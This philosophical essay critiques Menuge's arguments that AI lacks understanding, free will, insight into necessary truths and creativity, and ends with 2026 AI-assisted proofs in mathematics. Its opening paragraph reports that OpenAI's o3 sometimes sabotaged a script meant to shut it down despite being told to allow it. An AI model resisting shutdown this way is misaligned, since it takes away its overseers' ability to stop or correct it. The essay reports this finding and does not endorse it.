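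If "instructions" means what somebody tells an LLM to do, this is wrong. Chatbots often refuse requests, and in August 2025 Anthropic let two Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. The same year Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged a script for shutting it down, even when it was told to allow the shutdown. Menuge would say that training caused this behaviour and that the models could not have done otherwise. A physicalist will say that earlier causes also explain why a driver speeds. Disobedience alone doesn't separate people from machines, so Menuge needs to show that people have a deeper kind of freedom.

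### Active power

Menuge says that someone could know she was in a loop and still not get out, because she might watch herself repeat the instructions as a "passive spectator". To stop, she would need free will, by which he means the same active power that he thinks reasoning requires. Machines have only what he calls passive liabilities, like salt's tendency to dissolve in water. A computer's data and instructions usually determine what it does next. Engineers could add something random, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, but earlier events would then fix the probability of each outcome, and the machine could not change it.

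Menuge explains the difference with Aristotle's distinction between substances and artefacts. A chicken embryo develops by an internal principle and remains the same living thing while its matter changes. A computer is an aggregate, which becomes a different aggregate as soon as a part changes. Menuge thinks that only a substance can have active power. But a physicalist can agree that a chicken is more unified than a computer and still think that the chicken is wholly physical. To get from substances to souls, Menuge adds that reasons guide human choices and that this makes the power immaterial. This step relies on the argument from reason and so has all the same difficulties.

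One can doubt that AI systems are agents without accepting any of this. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current systems lack genuine agency partly because they work within the rigid limits of pre-programmed objectives. This criticism might not apply to future systems. Zambak, by contrast, argues in *Free Will and Artificial Intelligence* that free will requires only the right kind of action, and that AI can have it because programmers can model such action.

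Menuge looks to psychology for evidence of active power, starting with selective attention, which William James described in the nineteenth century. In Menuge's example, he can tune in to his old friend JP at a noisy party and tune out everyone else. The same sounds reach his ears whether or not he does this, so he concludes that people can process the same data in different ways just because of their interests, while a computer with given instructions cannot.

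Menuge holds different things constant in the two cases. He fixes all of the computer's data and instructions, but in his own case he fixes only the sounds and lets his interests vary, since he tunes in after seeing JP and wanting to hear him. An LLM also processes the same article differently if one user asks about its dates and another about its grammar. To show that he has active power, Menuge would need to have acted differently on two occasions when his whole state, including his wishes, was the same, and nobody can run that experiment.

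### Two brain studies

Menuge's first piece of evidence that the will can change the brain is *Rethinking Feelings* (2002), a study in which Ochsner, Bunge and colleagues showed disturbing photographs to 15 healthy volunteers in a brain scanner. After four seconds, the word "Attend" or "Reappraise" appeared under the photograph for another four. "Attend" meant being aware of their feelings without trying to change them. "Reappraise" meant reinterpreting the scene so that it no longer upset them, for instance by making up a less grim story about it. The volunteers then rated how bad they felt, with 4 as the strongest rating. For the one-third of photographs that each volunteer found worst, ratings averaged 3.48 on "Attend" trials and 1.90 on "Reappraise" trials.

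Menuge calls these volunteers patients, but the study tested no therapy. He says that their reactions diminished "over time", although the study compared two kinds of trial, not earlier trials with later ones. He also says that on "Attend" trials they processed the images passively, like machines. But they were following an instruction on those trials too, and the researchers chose it because it also required attention to emotion.

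More importantly, he doesn't mention the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain important for planning and self-control. He reports that reappraisal reduced activity in emotional areas, and activity did fall in the medial orbitofrontal cortex and, less clearly, in the amygdala. But it also rose in several other parts of the prefrontal cortex. Ochsner and colleagues thought their results supported the idea that these areas construct the new interpretation, which then modulates the emotional response. According to *Reappraisal-related downregulation of amygdala BOLD activation occurs only during the late trial* (2022), later studies have consistently found the prefrontal increase, but have found the drop in the amygdala less consistently. Researchers still debate how the two regions interact, as *Frontal theta oscillations during emotion regulation in people with borderline personality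 disorder* (2024) notes.

Menuge's other example is obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Someone with OCD may feel driven to check a door repeatedly while knowing it is locked. Menuge compares this to an infinite loop in the brain. The psychiatrist Jeffrey Schwartz taught patients to recognise the urge as a symptom, distance themselves from it and do something else. Menuge says the patients' brains changed within ten weeks and that the critical element was their willpower.

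Schwartz, Stoessel and colleagues (1996), in *Systematic Changes in Cerebral Glucose Metabolic Rate After Successful Behavior Modification Treatment*, measured glucose use in the brains of nine patients before and after ten weeks of treatment, and pooled the results with those of nine similar people from an earlier study. Activity in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, fell more in patients who responded well than in those who responded poorly. Before treatment, caudate activity correlated with activity in the orbital cortex, above the eyes, and this correlation weakened after effective treatment.

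The numbers are small, and a brain scan does not show whether an effort of will caused the change. The treatment included exposure and response prevention, in which patients face whatever triggers the urge and refrain from acting on it. Menuge contrasts Schwartz's approach with "passive conditioning", but the study's abstract calls this type of therapy "deconditioning". Drugs can produce a similar change. The review *Neurobiological outcomes of cognitive behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which activity in the right caudate fell both in patients who responded to behaviour therapy and in patients who responded to the drug fluoxetine. Effort may well make the therapy work, but the fall in caudate activity is not a sign of effort.

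Materialists can say that in both studies one brain system was regulating another. Menuge objects that the therapy depends on conscious attention, and that no physical description of a brain implies that it is conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this the hard problem of consciousness. Menuge argues that, unless consciousness has no effects, we therefore have to consider that something non-physical can change the brain. He also objects that patients follow the therapy *in order to* get better, while physical descriptions of the brain include no goals.

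This leaves out the view that conscious attention is a brain process, in which case it can affect the brain without being non-physical. The hard problem is a difficulty for that view, since nobody has explained why any brain process should feel like something. But Chalmers doesn't infer from it that people have souls. Regulation doesn't require conscious goals, since a thermostat can regulate a boiler without having any. And even if consciousness were non-physical, the studies would not show that the patients' decisions were free from earlier causes. Some patients try harder than others, perhaps because of their temperament, their therapist or how ill they are.

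On the podcast, Robert Marks added an argument based on the power to veto an impulse, which the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet reportedly called "free won't". Marks used this power to give up smoking, and said that nobody had found a brain signal that corresponds to it. But Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard reported such a signal in 2007. They found that part of the frontal cortex was more active when people cancelled a planned action than when they carried it out.

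### Who should decide

Menuge reasons that if machines have neither understanding nor free will, they are not moral agents. He told ID the Future that he would be "astonished and impressed" if an AI system showed that it understood moral rules or the value of human beings. Developers can train self-driving cars on trolley problems about whom a vehicle should hit if it can't avoid everyone. But Menuge argues that we never see good and evil with our senses or interact with them physically, and that a purely physical system therefore has no access to them. He said he had discussed morality in a "paper in Turkey" and in another he had just finished.

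Philosophers who think that moral facts are facts about human welfare, or that there are no moral facts, will reject this reasoning. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that attempts to build ethics into machines start from a mistaken idea of what ethics is.

Menuge fears an "agentic shift", a term he takes from the media critic Neil Postman's book *Technopoly*. In such a shift, people hand over the prerogatives of rational agents to something that cannot exercise them. He suspects this appeals to people partly because nobody then has to take the blame. If brain surgery goes wrong after a doctor has relied on AI, the doctor can point to the company that designed the AI. Menuge thinks the doctor may still be responsible for not checking whether anyone could explain the system's results. He would let AI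 search through large amounts of data, but have a human make the final decision whenever it is morally weighty.

Menuge believes that machines have no minds, but he doesn't think this makes them safe. He mentioned parents who had told Congress that AI systems contributed to their teenage sons' suicides. He said users credit such systems with compassion because they talk like people and sometimes give good advice. But a system that doesn't care about people or know why they are valuable, he said, may sooner or later "betray us". He also worries that compliant chatbot companions make their users selfish. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) share his concern for users and argue that people who treat chatbots like moral agents may violate their own self-respect.

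Menuge doesn't want people to avoid AI. When Concordia University Wisconsin opened an AI laboratory in October 2025, he said the university's AI degree must emphasise both the powers of the soul and the ethical use of the technology.

The case for leaving moral decisions to humans doesn't depend on the soul, though. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for their dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision, even if experts agree that a machine would decide correctly. This is a firmer basis than Menuge's complaint that AI systems are black boxes, since Dorobantu and Wilks contend in *Moral Orthoses* that human moral decisions are not much more transparent. But giving a human the final decision achieves little if they approve whatever the machine recommends. Menuge's doctor would need to understand the recommendation well enough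 to reject it, and have the time to do so.

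## Necessary truths and new ideas

Menuge's argument about the fourth power also starts with the logic student who proves that modus ponens never leads from truth to falsehood. He thinks she learns that the rule is a necessary truth, a statement that could not have been false. He holds that LLMs, brains and all other adaptive physical systems can never recognise such truths, and told ID the Future that this was "the biggest challenge to AI".

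His reason is that these systems learn from experience, which shows only what has happened so far. A coin that has landed heads a billion times in a row may still land tails next time. Immanuel Kant made the same point in the eighteenth century when he wrote that experience can teach us that something is so, but not that it has to be. Lewis applied it to the rule that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. He believed this because "I see that it 'must' be so", not because he had never caught such things "behaving otherwise". According to Menuge, a machine that has found modus ponens in a million textbooks may conclude only that it will probably work again.

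### Proving that modus ponens cannot fail

The student begins with a truth table. Logicians count "if P then Q" as false only when P is true and Q is false.

| P | Q | If P then Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The premises of modus ponens are "if P then Q" and P. Both are true only in the first row of the truth table, where the conclusion, Q, is also true, so the rule cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The premises of affirming the consequent are "if P then Q" and Q. Both are true in the third row, but the conclusion, P, is false there.

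The table deals with a single use of the rule, but a proof can use it any number of times. To cover every case, the student uses mathematical induction, which despite its name is a form of deduction. She considers any proof in which each line is either a true premise or follows from earlier lines by modus ponens:

1. Nothing comes before the first line, so it must be a premise and is therefore true.
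2. Suppose that every line up to line *n* is true. If the next line is a premise, it is true. If it follows from two earlier lines by modus ponens, those lines are true, so the table shows that it is true as well.
3. So the second line is true because the first is, the third is true because the first two are, and so on without end.

This short argument covers infinitely many proofs, including ones that nobody will ever write.

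But any current chatbot can write it out too. Menuge said on the podcast that an LLM which finds a necessary truth could not "ever prove that it is necessarily true", because it only picked up a pattern from past examples. In the ordinary sense of "prove", this is wrong. A proof covers every case because of its steps, no matter how its author learned to write proofs. Menuge points out that the student also learned from a limited number of examples in textbooks and on whiteboards.

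When the podcast's other host, Pat Flynn, asked whether machines perform deductions or only mimic them, Menuge said that a machine can act in accordance with reason without grasping that its results are necessary. It is hard to see what a machine could do to change his mind. If it wrote a proof, found the mistake in a faulty version and adapted the method to an unfamiliar system of logic, he could still say it was only acting in accordance with reason. Yet teachers use tasks like these to find out whether a student has understood. Menuge could appeal to his point that other people resemble him far more than machines do. That is reasonable, but then his conclusion doesn't depend on anything that machines fail to do.

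Another problem with using the proof as evidence of insight is that step 2 itself relies on modus ponens (if the earlier lines are true, the next one is; they are true; so the next one is). The proof therefore could not help anyone who seriously doubted the rule. Menuge accepts that justification has to stop somewhere. Following Aristotle, he said on the podcast that some truths must be self-evident, or every argument would need another to support it, without end. But when Marks mentioned Euclid's axioms, Menuge warned that people had thought the axiom about parallel lines was self-evident, and it turned out not to be necessarily true. So a claim can seem necessarily true to people when it is not.

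### How anyone could know about numbers

The fourth power also depends on Menuge's claim that abstract objects, such as numbers, propositions and logical relations, exist outside space and time and so cannot act on a computer or a brain. He concludes in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* that the soul knows about them through a "direct, non-sensory form of perception", and refers readers to his 2016 article "Knowledge of Abstracta" for a fuller defence.

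The American philosopher Paul Benacerraf described the difficulty with such views in 1973. People know that a cat is on the mat because light from the cat reaches their eyes. If numbers have no effects on anything, nothing comparable connects them to a mind. Making the mind immaterial does not supply a connection. Menuge told the podcast that we don't need to interact with abstract objects because "We simply perceive them". Calling this ability perception does not explain how it works. If a soul can know about numbers without interacting with them, a materialist may ask why a brain can't.

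Hartry Field later restated the problem without assuming that knowledge needs a causal link. He argued that mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are mostly true, and that this would be an astonishing coincidence if nothing explained it. A theist such as Menuge could say that God designed human minds to get mathematics right. That would explain why the beliefs are mostly true, but a God who can design souls to get mathematics right could presumably design brains to do so too.

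Materialists have several answers. Field denied that numbers exist. Others say that modus ponens holds because of what "if" means, so anyone who accepts "if P then Q" and P but refuses to accept Q is not using the word in the logician's sense. Recognising that modus ponens is necessary would then require only knowing how to use a word, rather than contact with an abstract object. W. V. Quine objected in 1936 that people can adopt only a limited number of conventions about words, and would already need logic to derive infinitely many logical truths from them. So materialists have no easy solution, but Menuge hasn't shown that souls make the problem easier.

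### Flying machines and green blood

Menuge's fifth power is non-combinatorial creativity. He draws on the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinatorial creativity joins familiar ideas, as fusion cooking does. Exploratory creativity searches for possibilities within fixed rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.

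Menuge grants that AI combines ideas well and can model some exploration. His example is AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. He doubts that AI will ever transform a field, or make a "leap in conceptual space" to something without precedent. But Boden thought programs could produce ideas of all three kinds (combinational, exploratory and transformational), for instance by altering their own rules and keeping the changes that proved useful.

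Several of Menuge's examples of leaps look like combinations of familiar ideas. He says that Leonardo da Vinci, who designed an "aerial screw", reasoned that since there were flying creatures and there were machines, perhaps there could be flying machines. Leonardo also had some precedent, because medieval European children had toys with a small rotor that flew up when they pulled a string. Menuge also says there were no powered aircraft when Jules Verne imagined a propeller-driven airship in 1886, but Henri Giffard had flown a steam-powered one in 1852. Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer in the nineteenth century, took his punched cards from the Jacquard loom. These were still great inventions, which suggests that combining ideas can achieve more than Menuge allows.

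Einstein and Gödel are better examples. Newton's physics assumed that space was flat. Einstein dropped this assumption and explained gravity as a curvature of space-time, which implied that light bends near massive objects, as Arthur Eddington confirmed in 1919. Kurt Gödel challenged the distinction between statements of arithmetic, such as "2 + 2 = 4", and statements about arithmetic, such as "arithmetic is consistent". He gave every formula a code number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He could then construct a sentence that is true if and only if the system of arithmetic cannot prove it. If the system proves only truths, it cannot prove this sentence, so the sentence is true. Menuge is right that neither man could have reached his result just by extending existing examples. But both also borrowed from earlier work, as Einstein used the geometry of curved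 spaces that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s, and Gödel noted the likeness between his sentence and the ancient liar paradox.

Menuge thinks people can form new ideas because they can abstract. J. R. R. Tolkien wrote that someone who can take green from grass can put it on a man's face and produce a horror, and on the podcast Menuge imagined green blood. He says a machine is given only particular green things and never acquires the universal concept of greenness. But green blood combines a known colour with a known liquid, so it is an example of what Boden calls combinatorial creativity, which machines manage easily. In 2021 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E was already drawing armchairs in the shape of avocados.

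Menuge proposes a harder test. Engineers would give an AI system only input from the physical world equivalent to what people get through their senses, and see whether it invented coherent worlds with different basic principles, like Tolkien's Middle-earth. He expects it to fail. However, he doesn't say whether books count as sensory input. Tolkien was a scholar of Old English and took his dwarves' names from an Old Norse poem. If books count, an LLM's training on text should count too, and if they don't, nobody knows whether Tolkien would have passed.

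A few researchers have tried training models on something like a child's experience. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera on one small child's head and a transcript of what people said nearby. When given a word and four pictures, the model picked the matching picture about 62% of the time, a much simpler task than inventing a fictional world like Middle-earth.

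### Model collapse

Menuge's experimental evidence against machine creativity is model collapse, the decline of models that train on their own output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported it in *Nature* in 2024. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million weights, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote continuations for the passages in that collection, producing an artificial collection of the same size. The researchers trained the next generation on this artificial collection and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church building, the first model continued with more about architecture. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

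English architecture was only the subject of the sample passage, but Menuge says the model trained on data about it. He also leaves out a second version of the experiment, in which the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every generation's training data and the models got only slightly worse. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the original data and added each generation's output to it, and their language models did not collapse.

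This confirms Menuge's view that AI needs a supply of human work, but only for models that just imitate text. Each generation of these models learns from a limited sample of the previous one's output, so rare things drop out by chance and errors build up. The original experiment had no step that separated good output from bad. Systems that can check their results can learn a great deal from their own output. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, played millions of games against itself, and beat the strongest existing programs. It did not need human games to keep improving, although Menuge would call this exploration because people had fixed the rules.

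### The mathematics of 2026

Marks suggested a test that is easier to apply. He distinguished "horizontal" innovation, which combines known ideas, from "vertical" innovation, which he counted as real creativity. His example of horizontal innovation was OpenAI's solution of a problem posed by Paul Erdős, about how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. He said the AI had succeeded by using an area of mathematics that others had not tried. In his view, it would show real creativity if it solved a problem that mathematicians had studied intensively for a long time, such as Goldbach's conjecture, the Collatz conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis.

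Menuge called this "a very fair way of putting it". Marks later added that the AI would have to work without human intervention, and said "it isn't going to happen". ID the Future rebroadcast the conversation on 2 September 2026. The original must date from late spring or summer that year, because OpenAI announced the Erdős result in May (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

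On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. It states that every zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lies on a single line in the plane of complex numbers. Computers had already checked more than 12 trillion zeros, which is the sort of evidence Menuge says machines are limited to, but the proof covers all the zeros.

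Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

This doesn't meet Marks's condition, because Alpöge contributed a lot. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The work was divided similarly in an earlier attempt. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a lesser result about the zeros. According to Claude (2026),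 a paper that names the model as its author, the argument was Claude's, while Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation.

But Marks's condition tests independence more than creativity. A doctoral student can still have the decisive idea even if a supervisor suggests the problem and the general approach. Marks said the human guide should probably get the credit, but in this case the guide gives much of it to the machine.

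Other results needed less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. It is less clear how independently OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in September. The announcement set off a dispute over how much human mathematicians had contributed, and Williams notes that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster were working on a rival proof.

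It is harder to say whether the Riemann proof needed new concepts. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. Marks would call such a connection horizontal innovation, so horizontal innovation might be enough to solve even a problem that had been open since 1859. Williams adds that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet what new ideas it contains.

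One step that Alpöge describes does resemble Menuge's leaps. An older argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis, uses functions that equal zero several times over at the same point. This repetition, called multiplicity, is hard to find among whole numbers. Ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to imitate it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, each standing in for one repetition. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and Alpöge expects that suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. Menuge praises Verne for seeing that the concept of a ship could apply beyond the sea, and Alpöge and Claude similarly extended multiplicity to a setting where it had not seemed to apply.

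Menuge might reply that Claude was exploring a space that the axioms of mathematics had already fixed. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem also follows from fixed axioms, and logicians have checked its proof by computer. If every result that follows from existing axioms is merely exploratory, then Gödel's theorem was merely exploratory too.

The Riemann proof came at the end of what Williams calls the "craziest six months in math history", which began with the Erdős result in May and included the Navier–Stokes solution and OpenAI's October release. Marks had said that AI succeeded in mathematics competitions because its training text already contained the answers. That cannot explain how AI solved problems that nobody had solved before.

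The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, deny that such results are proofs. They argue that a proof must give people insight and understanding, which 17 million lines of code do not. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In Menuge's terms, people have found a truth without yet having insight into it. If mathematicians turn the code into a readable argument, De Toffoli and Duede could accept it as a proof, although nothing about Claude would have changed. Their objection is about people's understanding, and it leaves open whether Claude understood anything when it found the argument.
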